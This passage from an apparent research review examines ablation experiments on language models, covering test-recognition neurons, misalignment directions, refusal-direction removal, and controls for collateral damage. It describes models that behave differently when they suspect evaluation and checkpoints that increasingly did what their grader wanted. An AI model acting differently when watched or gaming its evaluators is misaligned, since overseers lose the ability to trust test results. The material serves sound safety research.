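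Ablating at every layer lowered the rate further, to 3.1%, but made more answers incoherent. Drake and Eberstadt calculated the rate over all responses and counted only coherent ones as misaligned, so incoherence alone lowers it. The single-band result is more trustworthy because the share of coherent answers stayed about the same. But it comes from one training run, and the researchers estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions they tested on.

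The direction also comes from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, so it is not surprising that removing it makes answers more aligned. The experiment shows that ablating one direction can control the model's behavior, but not that the model behaved badly because of how it represented itself.

As with the pain direction, adding and ablating a misalignment direction gave different results. The researchers built a second misalignment vector from the original Qwen model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. Adding it raised the rate of misaligned answers in all three models they tried, including the original. Ablating it in the medical model left the rate at 27.3%, while ablating the model's own direction in the same run left it at 10.1%. Adding a direction shows what it can cause, which may be quite different from what it was doing in the model before the intervention.

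The effect of an intervention also depends on its timing. When the researchers steered the model away from its misalignment direction during the medical fine-tuning, the finished model was more misaligned, at 28.4% on average over three runs instead of 19.2%. Steering away from random directions gave 12.0%. The researchers suggest that training compensated by pushing the model further along the misalignment direction. Likewise, removing a self-model during training could have the opposite effect to removing it afterward.

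### Finding the neurons behind talk of a test

Feng and colleagues ablated neurons to find out why models refuse less when they no longer recognize a test. They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each of its 64 layers has 27,648 neurons, for a total of about 1.77 million. Neuron $j$ adds $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where the activation $a_j$ changes with the text and the output vector $w_j$ is fixed.

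The researchers first had the model attempt 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for AI agents, five times each. Another model read the reasoning and quoted any passage that suspected a test of the model. This gave two groups of tokens, those in sentences that voiced the suspicion ($\mathcal V$) and all other tokens from the same pieces of reasoning ($\mathcal O$). For each neuron, they calculated how far apart its average activations on the two groups were, in standard deviations:

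$$d_j = \frac{\mu_j(\mathcal V) - \mu_j(\mathcal O)}{s_j}$$

They ranked all neurons by the size of $d_j$, whether positive or negative, and selected between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top.

Comparing sentences within the same piece of reasoning keeps the task and topic constant, unlike comparing benchmark questions with real chats. But a sentence often contains both the suspicion of a test and the model's reaction to it, as in "The user might be testing, so I need to respond appropriately." The selection could therefore still favor neurons for responding carefully, even though only 3 of the 147 sentences mentioned refusal explicitly.

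The researchers examined 20 of the top neurons to see which words they promote. Nine mainly promoted words such as "test" and "testing", and one promoted "refuse", "avoid" and "safeguard". A ranking designed to find test recognition therefore included at least one neuron whose output looks like refusal.

Feng and colleagues ablated the selected neurons by fixing each one at $\mu_j(\mathcal O)$, its average activation on tokens outside the sentences about tests, while the model read the prompt, reasoned and answered. On the tokens used for the ranking, this leaves the neuron's average activation unchanged outside those sentences and, inside them, removes exactly the difference that led to its selection.

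As a control, they drew random neurons from outside the top 50,000, matching the number of selected neurons in each layer, and fixed each at its own average. The control doesn't match the size of the resulting change in the residual stream, so a larger effect from the selected neurons could partly reflect a larger edit.

Without ablation, the models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Ablating 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reduced this to at most 1.4% for every model and benchmark, while ablating random neurons had little effect. Ablating neurons found on one benchmark also reduced these mentions on others.

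Ablating 30,000 neurons seemed to leave QwQ-32B's general ability intact. Its score went from 66.0% to 67.3% on graduate-level science questions, from 84.0% to 83.9% on mathematics, and from 86.7% to 86.2% on following instructions. These figures come from two runs on the first 100 items of each benchmark, enough to rule out a collapse but not a loss of a few points.

A model might stop mentioning tests but still recognize them, so the researchers built a separate probe, which distinguished testing from deployment texts with an AUROC of 0.81. On recorded sentences that voiced suspicion, ablating 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. On prompts, before the model had written anything, the drops were 1.98 and 1.07. More than half of the drop on prompts could therefore come from disturbing any 30,000 neurons. The probe may also respond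 to something other than test recognition, as earlier probes did.

### Refusal falls even where nobody mentions a test

The model also refused fewer harmful requests after the ablation. The simplest explanation, that it had been refusing because it read its own remarks about a test, is doubtful because steering reduced refusal almost as much while leaving most of those remarks in place. Feng and colleagues steered QwQ-32B toward deployment with a vector computed from the 16 prompt pairs of Hua, Qin and colleagues. On AgentHarm, this lowered refusal from 31.0% to 23.1% and talk of tests from 14.0% to 11.0%. Ablating 10,000 neurons lowered refusal to 22.3% and talk of tests to 1.5%.

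A more direct check used SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests, and kept only those on which the model never mentioned a test, either normally or under any size of ablation. That left about 400 requests in each of three runs. Ablating 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, although there was no mention of a test to remove. With random neurons ablated instead, the rate was 54.5%.

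| Neurons ablated | Change in refusal (points) | Difference from random neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 | −3.1 | −1.4 |
| 10,000 | −5.5 | −4.1 |
| 20,000 | −9.3 | −9.7 |
| 30,000 | −10.1 | −8.1 |

Ablating the first 5,000 neurons ended nearly all talk of tests, but most of the loss came after that. The neurons further down the ranking are less specific to such talk. They may carry unspoken recognition of a test, or they may do other things that refusal depends on.

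The comparison with random neurons is slightly uneven. Under random ablation, the model mentioned a test in 5% to 9% of runs, and the researchers did not exclude the requests in those runs. Since the model usually refuses after mentioning a test, this may have raised the refusal rate in the control. The effect is probably small, because random ablation never changed the refusal rate by more than 2 points.

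In a second check, the researchers took 108 runs in which the model had mentioned a test, kept the text through that sentence, and ablated the neurons only from there on. Refusal fell by at most 2.2 points. However, the model refused about 95% of the time from these starting points, so the mention of a test may have determined the outcome before the ablation could have much effect.

### Ablating the neurons but keeping their refusal component

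Another explanation involves the output vectors of the selected neurons. Feng and colleagues compared each vector with the refusal direction at its layer and marked the 0.1% of neurons in each layer most closely aligned with it, positively or negatively. These closely aligned neurons were four to six times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. But only 111 of the top 30,000 were marked, and the average alignment of the whole set was barely above the random level.

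To measure what this alignment contributes, the researchers designed an ablation that leaves it in place. Let $o$ be the normal output of a layer's block of neurons, and let $m_j$ be the value at which they fix neuron $j$. Ablating the set $S$ changes the output by

$$\Delta = \sum_{j\in S}(m_j - a_j)\,w_j$$

The plain ablation passes on $o + \Delta$. The repaired version first removes from the change its component along the refusal direction $\hat r$, scaled to length one:

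$$u = o + (I - \hat r\,\hat r^\top)\,\Delta$$

For example, if $\hat r = (0,1)$, $o = (3,4)$ and $\Delta = (-2,-1)$, the plain ablation gives $(1,3)$ and the repaired one gives $(1,4)$, which leaves the second coordinate, the one that carries refusal, unchanged. The researchers used a separate refusal direction for each layer, computed at the end of the prompt from requests the model almost always refused and requests it almost always fulfilled.

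On AgentHarm, the repaired ablation suppressed mentions of testing about as well as the plain ablation and restored some of the refusals that the plain one had removed. One task told the model to post hateful comments about refugees. The unedited model's reasoning raised the possibility that the user was testing it, and the model refused. With 30,000 neurons ablated, it published the posts in the benchmark's simulated environment. With the repair, it refused without mentioning a test, on the grounds that promoting hate was against its guidelines.

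The repair also makes it possible to divide up the loss of refusal. Let $\rho_A$ be the refusal rate without ablation, $\rho_B$ the rate with the plain ablation and $\rho_C$ the rate with the repaired one. Then

$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_B - \rho_C) + (\rho_C - \rho_A)$$

The first term is the effect of the neurons writing along the refusal direction, because that is the only difference between the two ablations. Feng and colleagues split the second term by whether the unedited model had mentioned a test in that run. When it had, the change might come from the absence of that mention, while in the other runs it must come from unspoken recognition or some other effect inside the model.

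With 10,000 neurons, refusal on SorryBench fell from 59.7% to 54.0%, and the repair raised it to 57.3%. The write to the refusal direction therefore accounts for 3.3 points of the 5.7-point drop. The table gives the three shares, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Neurons ablated | Fall in refusal (points) | Missing text | Write to refusal direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
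| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The missing text explains little, possibly nothing. The estimate is also an upper limit, because ablation weakens unspoken recognition in those runs too. The 39% to 47% in the last column is an upper limit on what unspoken recognition contributes in runs without such text, because it includes any other damage from the ablation.

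The share for the refusal direction is approximate because it depends on which direction the researchers protect. When they used a single direction from layer 44 instead of one per layer, the estimates were 35% and 55%. As in Li and colleagues' steering experiments, the repair doesn't capture any effect through other refusal directions or later layers, while the last column includes both kinds of effect.

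Feng and colleagues conclude that the same neurons carry both test recognition and a component of refusal. The split does not show whether that component is collateral damage or the route by which recognizing a test leads to refusal. They acknowledge that they tested few model families, that their ranking may select neurons that have several functions or respond to superficial features of the text, and that a difference in means does not capture every direction involved in refusal.

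### How these neurons grow during training

Feng and colleagues also tracked the neurons through the training of OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes intermediate checkpoints. They compared three checkpoints, taken after fine-tuning on example responses, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

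On harmful requests, outputs from the first two checkpoints mentioned being tested about equally often, while outputs from the third did so much more often. The number of neurons with a $d_j$ above 1 or below −1 also grew from the first checkpoint to the last, and the top neurons distinguished talk of tests from other reasoning more sharply. Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused this growth, because the early checkpoints produced fewer sentences about tests, and estimates from less data tend to exaggerate the size of $d_j$, which would make the growth look smaller.

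The researchers suggest that a model may learn during reinforcement learning to anticipate what its evaluators will reward, and learn to recognize evaluations as a byproduct. That would fit the o3 checkpoints that increasingly did what they believed their grader wanted. But the researchers caution that the neurons may not be the cause of the increased talk of tests, because the same training could produce both the talk and more neurons that respond to it. They analyzed refusal only in QwQ-32B, so the OLMo results do not show whether reinforcement learning also ties test recognition more closely to refusal.

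## Tests and controls that detect collateral damage

Ablating a self-model can also change a model's language, knowledge or values. To detect these changes, researchers first confirm that the self-model is gone. They then check that the output is still coherent, test general ability, test conduct that shouldn't depend on the self-model, and repeat the measurements with control edits. They follow this order because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. For example, a refusal rate means little if the model is writing gibberish.

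### Confirming that the target is gone

Projecting out a probe's direction always sets that probe's score to zero, so rerunning the same probe at that layer can't show whether the information is gone. Researchers should train new probes on the edited activations, at that layer and later ones, and score them on new prompts. Some of these probes should be small neural networks, because linear erasure often leaves behind information that is encoded nonlinearly. Researchers can also ask the model what it is and whether it is being tested.

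A drop in a probe's score also needs a control, because random neurons produced more than half of the drop that Feng and colleagues measured on prompts.

It also helps to check beforehand that the direction doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction on each half of its examples, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. A value near zero would have suggested that each version mostly captured quirks of its own half.

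### Fluency, relevance and overall disturbance

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept. Their 15 metrics cover seven dimensions:

- how clearly the output expresses the concept;
- language quality;
- task capabilities;
- safety and reliability;
- how well the effect carries over to other languages;
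- how many training examples the method needs;
- how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

These methods add a concept rather than remove one, so the amount of damage may be different for ablation.

Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. The two ratings can fall by different amounts. FLAS, a method that trains a network to move activations toward a concept, lowered Gemma 2 2B's fluency rating by 0.15 points and its relevance rating by 0.67.

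Damage can also be worse in languages other than the one researchers test first. Steering with a difference in means lowered fluency by 0.26 points in English and by an average of 0.58 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, although it was about equally effective at introducing the concept. Researchers who build a self-model ablation from English prompts should check its side effects in other languages.

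Incoherent answers can distort a measure of behavior in either direction. The scorer that Feng and colleagues used on SorryBench counted any answer that didn't fulfill the request as a refusal, so incoherent answers would have hidden a drop in refusals. In the hypothetical example at the start, where refusals fell from 92 to 60, the scorer may have counted incoherent answers as compliance. If 20 of the 40 non-refusals were incoherent, compliance would have risen from 8 to 20 rather than to 40. Reporting refusals, compliance and incoherent answers separately avoids both errors.

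A cheaper check compares the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$, and $p'(t)$ is its probability after the edit. If two tokens each had probability 0.5 and the edit changes these to 0.71 and 0.29, the divergence is about 0.1.

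*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering side effects, discarded any setting whose average divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. But an average can hide severe damage on a few prompts. For example, an edit with a divergence of 0.9 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest would pass the filter.

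### Why a steady knowledge score is weak reassurance

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models. They also removed random directions as a control. The table shows each model's original accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions and the change in percentage points after each edit.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
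|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

No score moved by more than 2.1 points, but the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose in all seven edited models tested. The increases ranged from 10.6 points in Gemma-3-12B to 70.3 points in Qwen3-4B.

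The steady MMLU score is less surprising given that the researchers let the model write at most four tokens and scored the first answer letter. Questions about chemistry or law seldom call for a refusal, and the model has little opportunity to ramble or behave badly in a single letter. The score therefore rules out a broad loss of knowledge in the model but provides little evidence about its conduct.

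The idea of a range of safe edits goes back at least to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers steered 29 autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5, which they called the "sweet spot", preserved MMLU accuracy for all 29 features, and results on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, were similar.

Even within that range, features changed behavior they had no obvious connection to. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

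Adding tests of softer skills helps detect collateral damage. Lu and colleagues, for example, tested emotional intelligence when they capped activations along the Assistant Axis. But these tests still measure ability, so conduct must be tested separately.

### Conduct that should not depend on the self-model

Siu and colleagues steered three models to reduce refusal, bias or hallucination, and then measured everything else. Their benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behavior, reasoning, honesty and moral judgment. Two of the five methods they tested ablate a direction, and the other three add one. They define entanglement as the root-mean-square change across all datasets outside the area they steered:

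$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $D$ is the set of these datasets, and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering.

Squaring prevents gains and losses from canceling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, entanglement is 10 points. Yang and colleagues instead average eleven signed changes, so the same two changes would add nothing to their average. That average suits a developer who wants to know whether a model became worse overall, but a removal test needs to detect any change. Random fluctuations in the scores also add up in the root mean square instead of canceling, so researchers need to know how large it would be if they ran the unedited model twice.

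Social behavior and normative judgment (moral and political answers) changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Entanglement in these two areas exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. The largest single losses were 76% on a social behavior and 26% on commonsense morality. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another.

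Suppressing refusal severely damaged moral judgment in Llama-3.1-8B but had a negligible effect on it in Qwen-2.5-7B. Finding no collateral damage in one model therefore doesn't show that the same edit is harmless in another.

Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew as steering expressed the target concept more strongly. The strongest activation method on Gemma 2 9B raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, and the eleven side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects.

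Some weak edits improved unrelated scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains. This suggests overlap between concepts, since general disruption would usually lower scores in both directions. Researchers can apply the same logic to a removal test by amplifying the self-model direction as well as ablating it. If both edits lower refusal, general disruption becomes a more likely explanation, though very strong amplification could itself cause disruption.

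Some tests in a standard battery may measure the self-model itself, so researchers can't reuse the battery unchanged. For example, one of the social behaviors that Siu and colleagues measure is anthropomorphism, in which a model describes itself as having human traits. Ablating a self-model should change those descriptions, so that change isn't collateral damage. Better checks for collateral damage include judging whether a stranger acted wrongly, avoiding stereotypes and rating how dangerous a request is. Refusal can't be one of these checks because researchers are studying whether it depends on the self-model.

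### How much a random direction removes

The most common control, ablating a random unit direction, is weak because it usually removes little of the variance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that a learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions accounted for 0.049% to 0.259% on average, so ablating one removed less than a sixth as much.

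*From Behavior to Mechanism* checked that its random ablation changed the model's answers. The text differed in 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in another. This is a weak check, because a single different token early in an answer can change everything after it. Under random ablation, the behavior under study appeared in 19 and 23 answers, compared with 21 and 23 without any edit. Ablating the fitted direction reduced it to 9 and 5.

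*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a random subspace with as many dimensions as the target as its control. Removing this random subspace during fine-tuning reduced misalignment by only 0.7%. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a random subspace that the model uses as much as the target. They also drew only one random subspace, so they couldn't tell how much the result would vary.

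Removing a random direction can also do damage. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim asked models whether they had meant to give an answer, and compared ordinary answers with ones whose opening an attacker had written. Unedited, Qwen3-14B claimed to have meant ordinary answers 41.8 percentage points more often than the others. Removing the refusal direction reduced this gap to 0.5 points, and removing any one of ten random directions left it between −4.4 and −1.8 points. The model claimed about 74% of both kinds of answer after the refusal direction was removed, but about 85% of ordinary answers and 88% of the others after a random direction was removed. In Gemma-3-27B, removing random directions did not narrow the gap.

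### Matching the amount removed

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used an energy-matched control, which changes the activation at every token by the same amount as the target ablation, but along a random direction. The target ablation changed the outcome by 15.22 percentage points, whereas 20 random directions changed it by −1.88 points on average, and none matched the target ablation's effect.

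This control is strict but somewhat artificial. If an activation has a component of 5 along the target direction and 0.1 along a random direction, ablating the target subtracts 5 and leaves zero. Subtracting 5 along the random direction leaves −4.9, which may be a state the model never reaches on its own. The control therefore matches the size of the edit by steering along the random direction rather than ablating it.

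This problem doesn't arise with autoencoder units because researchers can remove activity that is already there. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) added control units in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream roughly matched the size of the target units' contribution.

Even edits of equal size may disturb a model unequally, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched steering vectors by KL divergence on neutral prompts. For a small push of strength $c$ along $v$, the divergence is approximately

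$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 100 times as large for the target as for a control, the control needs 10 times the strength to cause the same disturbance. Ablation has no strength to adjust, but researchers could choose control directions whose removal causes a similar divergence.

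Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, and it moved their behavioral score by 4.23. They compared it with 320 control directions of each of three kinds. The table shows the effect that 5% of the controls exceeded and how closely the controls aligned with the target.

| Control direction | Effect exceeded by 5% | Controls that beat the target | Standard deviation of cosine with target |
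|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random among the eight directions of greatest variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Built from the same pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Some high-variance directions had almost as large an effect as the target, although the target looks exceptional compared with fully random directions. The controls in the last row look like the fairest comparison because they come from the same data and method as the target. The researchers built each one by randomly reversing some of the differences between paired prompts before averaging them.

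Random signs don't reliably remove the target direction, however. If all the pairs differed by the same vector, reversing some would leave a shorter copy of that vector or its opposite, unless the two groups canceled exactly. Scaling that copy back to full length would restore the target or its opposite. Real pairs vary, but a quarter of Luo and colleagues' controls still had a cosine above 0.5 with the target, and the four that outperformed the target had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

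This contamination would be worse in a removal test, because ablating a direction and ablating its opposite are the same edit. Ablating a control removes a share of the target signal equal to the squared cosine between the two directions, which averages about $0.58^2$, or one third, for these controls. A researcher could mistake the resulting loss for a general effect of ablation. Reporting each control's cosine with the target would reveal the problem without running the model again.

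### Matching neurons and autoencoder units

Feng and colleagues matched their random neurons only by number and layer, which ignores how active the neurons are. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used random controls that matched activity more closely. The researchers ablated 26 autoencoder units associated with a model correcting itself after steering had pushed it off course, and then ablated three sets of 26 random units that fired about as often and as strongly.

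The model corrected itself much less after the targeted ablation, but not after the random ones. Both kinds of ablation had a similar effect on the quality of its first attempts, which suggests that they disturbed the model to a similar degree.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of small sets of neurons that a model can't do without, adds controls to test other explanations for the damage caused by ablating them. One control ablates neurons with unusually large weights, and another ablates random neurons from the same layer and type of weight matrix as the selected ones. A third ablates more and more random neurons until the damage matches that from the selected set, which took nearly 10% of all neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A removal test could use the same method to find how many random neurons must be ablated to lower refusal as much as ablating the selected ones does.

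A single random control set may be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a control ablation of attention heads with eight more random sets. The results in OLMo 1B had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points, so one set would have been enough, but the result in Pythia 1B depended mainly on which heads were in the set.

### Erasing an unrelated concept

Researchers can erase another meaningful concept and check whether each erasure mainly affects its own task. This shows what happens when a model loses information it uses, which random edits can't show. Billa (2026) did this in a side analysis in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a study of which layers change most during fine-tuning. Billa used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from each layer of BERT, with energy-matched random erasure as a control.

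Billa first measured how much each erasure shrank the distance between sentences that differed only in the concept. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank it by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for random erasure. A battery of five tasks then tested whether the effects were specific, and 8 of 11 checks passed. The three failures had different causes:

- **No room to fall.** BERT scored 96.3% on filling in "not" or "never" before any erasure. Billa considers the task too easy to reveal a loss.
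- **An effect in the wrong direction.** Erasing negation slightly improved performance on an inference task when averaged over the deeper layers. At layer 6 alone, it reduced accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, so averaging hid opposite effects.
- **Too much disturbance.** Erasing entailment changed some representations more than the battery allowed. Their cosine with the originals was supposed to stay above 0.95. Billa reports that three layers fell short, but of the three values given (0.941, 0.953 and 0.964), only the first does.

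A test battery for self-model ablation would need tasks on which scores can both rise and fall, with results reported separately for each layer. It could compare erasing the self-model with erasing an unrelated concept, such as sentiment, and measure how each affects self-description, sentiment and arithmetic. Refusal would again have to be the outcome under study rather than a check for collateral damage. Erasing an unrelated concept sometimes changes the outcome too, so researchers should test several such concepts as controls.

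None of the controls below can rule out an overlap between the self-model and refusal in particular, because an unrelated edit wouldn't reproduce it.

| Test or control | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New linear and nonlinear probes | Target information that survives the edit | Whether later layers use that information |
| Fluency and relevance ratings | Broken language and answers that stray from the question | Fluent, relevant answers that express different values |
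| KL divergence on ordinary prompts | Overall disturbance of the output | Severe damage on a few prompts |
| Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | Broad loss of ability | Changes in conduct |
| Conduct unrelated to the self-model | Shifts in morality, bias or politics | Damage to any conduct outside the battery |
| Random direction of length one | Effects of almost any edit at that place | Effects of removing activity the model uses |
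| Energy-matched random direction | Effects of the edit's size | Unequal sensitivity of later layers |
| Random neurons matched by layer and count | Effects of how many neurons the edit changes, and where | Differences in the neurons' activity and function |
| Direction built with random signs | Effects of the method used to build the direction | Specific effects, if the control still resembles the target |
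| Unrelated meaningful concept | Effects of losing any information the model uses | Overlap between the self-model and refusal |

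## What collateral damage does to a causal claim

Suppose researchers ablate a model's self-model, the edit passes every standard control, and the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. Three competing explanations fit this result, one of which is that the self-model had been driving refusal.

The ablation may have deleted part of the refusal signal directly or harmed the model more generally, for example by making it worse at working out what a request is for.

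The explanations make different predictions. If the ablation deleted part of the refusal signal, ablating an unrelated direction that overlaps that signal equally should lower refusal about as much. If it harmed the model generally, performance should also drop on other tasks that need the same skills. If the self-model was driving refusal, refusal should fall most on prompts where the self-model was most active. But even that pattern isn't conclusive, because in the earlier two-coordinate example, LEACE eliminated refusals on exactly the prompts where the model represented itself as an assistant, although refusal didn't depend on the self-model.

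Ordinary tests can also miss damage to a model's general capabilities. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, describes an experiment in which researchers ablated the ten most active Jacobian Lens directions at each token. The model could still classify texts and find answers in a passage, but its multi-step reasoning, translation and analogies collapsed. It did much better on math problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Recognizing that a harmless-looking request is part of a harmful plan probably takes several steps of reasoning, so an ablation could weaken refusal by damaging that reasoning without lowering scores on simple questions.

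### Damage that hides an effect

Collateral damage can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs, but would misbehave in 30% if it didn't recognize the tests. An ablation removes that recognition but also makes 40% of replies incoherent, and the scorer counts incoherent replies as harmless. The measured rate is then 18% instead of 30%. If two thirds of replies are incoherent, the measured rate is 10%, the same as before the ablation, so the ablation seems to have had no effect.

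Discarding the incoherent replies fixes this only if they would have contained misconduct as often as the rest had they been coherent. Long, multi-step replies may be the most likely both to become incoherent and to contain misconduct. Hua noticed that some results in Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 were based on fewer than 100 observations, and wondered whether incoherence was the reason.

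The strength of an edit matters for the same reason. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) steered models at every layer along a shift produced by fine-tuning. Stronger steering made the models more misaligned but eventually less coherent, and the strength required differed between models. A researcher who tried only one high strength could miss the misalignment.

An edited model can also become too weak to misbehave while remaining fluent. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion thread, argued that misalignment probably depends on high intelligence, so good behavior from an ablated model is weak evidence of good motives. A reply proposed control edits that lower performance by the same amount as the target ablation. If the control leaves misconduct unchanged and the target ablation raises it, lost ability can't explain the difference. But if both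 edits lower misconduct, the lost ability may be masking an increase that the target ablation would otherwise cause.

### Amnesic probing and its critics

Researchers developed this kind of test to study grammar. In *Amnesic Probing*, published in 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could detect a property poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the model's word predictions.

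The earlier experiments used two controls for collateral damage. One removed the same number of directions as the edit, but chose them at random. The other gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the later layers. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the edit had also removed something else.

Giving the labels back works less well when the property is correlated with conduct. Suppose researchers ablate a self-model whose label agrees with good conduct 80% of the time, and the ablation also deletes the refusal signal. Once they supply the self-model label, the retrained layers can restore most refusals by using the label in place of the missing signal. The recovery would look like evidence that refusal depended on the self-model, even if it never did.

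Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised a more basic objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). They proved that a probe is likely to use correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing whatever the probe uses then removes the correlated features too, and in the worst case destroys everything the model needs for its task.

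For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the self-model and the second represents conduct. The common prompts lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the rare ones at $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. A probe that uses only the sign of the first coordinate always gives the right self-model label, and the nearest prompts are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally is also always right, but its nearest prompts are 1.41 away. Training that favors a wide margin therefore produces the second probe. Projecting out that probe's direction sends both common prompts to $(0,0)$, which erases their conduct signal.

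The probe in this example has perfect accuracy, so a researcher can't use accuracy to detect the problem. A better check is to vary conduct while holding the self-model fixed and see whether the probe's score changes.

### Directions that change behavior by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that an edit can have the expected effect on behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use. They studied patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt, but the same thing can happen with ablation.

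Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first holds the self-model, but no later layer reads it. The second is always zero, although later layers would read it with a weight of 2. The third holds the refusal signal, which later layers read with a weight of 1. On a harmful request, the activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the refusal readout is $2\times0 + 1 = 1$.

Ablating the first coordinate gives $(0, 0, 1)$ and leaves refusal at 1, which is correct because refusal does not depend on the self-model. But ablating the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ gives $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the readout falls to $-1 + 1 = 0$. The refusal signal is still there, but the edit puts a value in the dormant second coordinate that cancels it. A researcher would see the self-model's probe score drop and refusals vanish together, and naturally connect the two.

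Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and in experiments on factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed their interpretation in a 2024 reply. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

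The dispute has limited relevance to self-model ablation because the risk depends on how researchers find the direction. A difference in means has no component along a coordinate that never varies, so it can't include a completely dormant one. But a search for the direction whose ablation changes behavior most can easily include dormant coordinates. If researchers choose a self-model direction by its effect on refusal, that effect is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

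### Claude vectors that disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed its feature for fake or suspicious content. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* says this is exactly what one would expect if the feature causally affected the model's behavior, though suppressing it could also have increased misbehavior by making the model more gullible.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, the unsteered model gave no misaligned responses and mentioned being evaluated more than 80% of the time. One steering vector reduced those mentions to zero without changing misalignment, while another raised misalignment to 8%.

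If test recognition alone had been preventing misalignment, and both vectors had removed that recognition and nothing else, both should have raised misalignment. Only one did, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The vector with no effect may have suppressed only the model's mentions of tests, or the other may have worsened the model's behavior directly.

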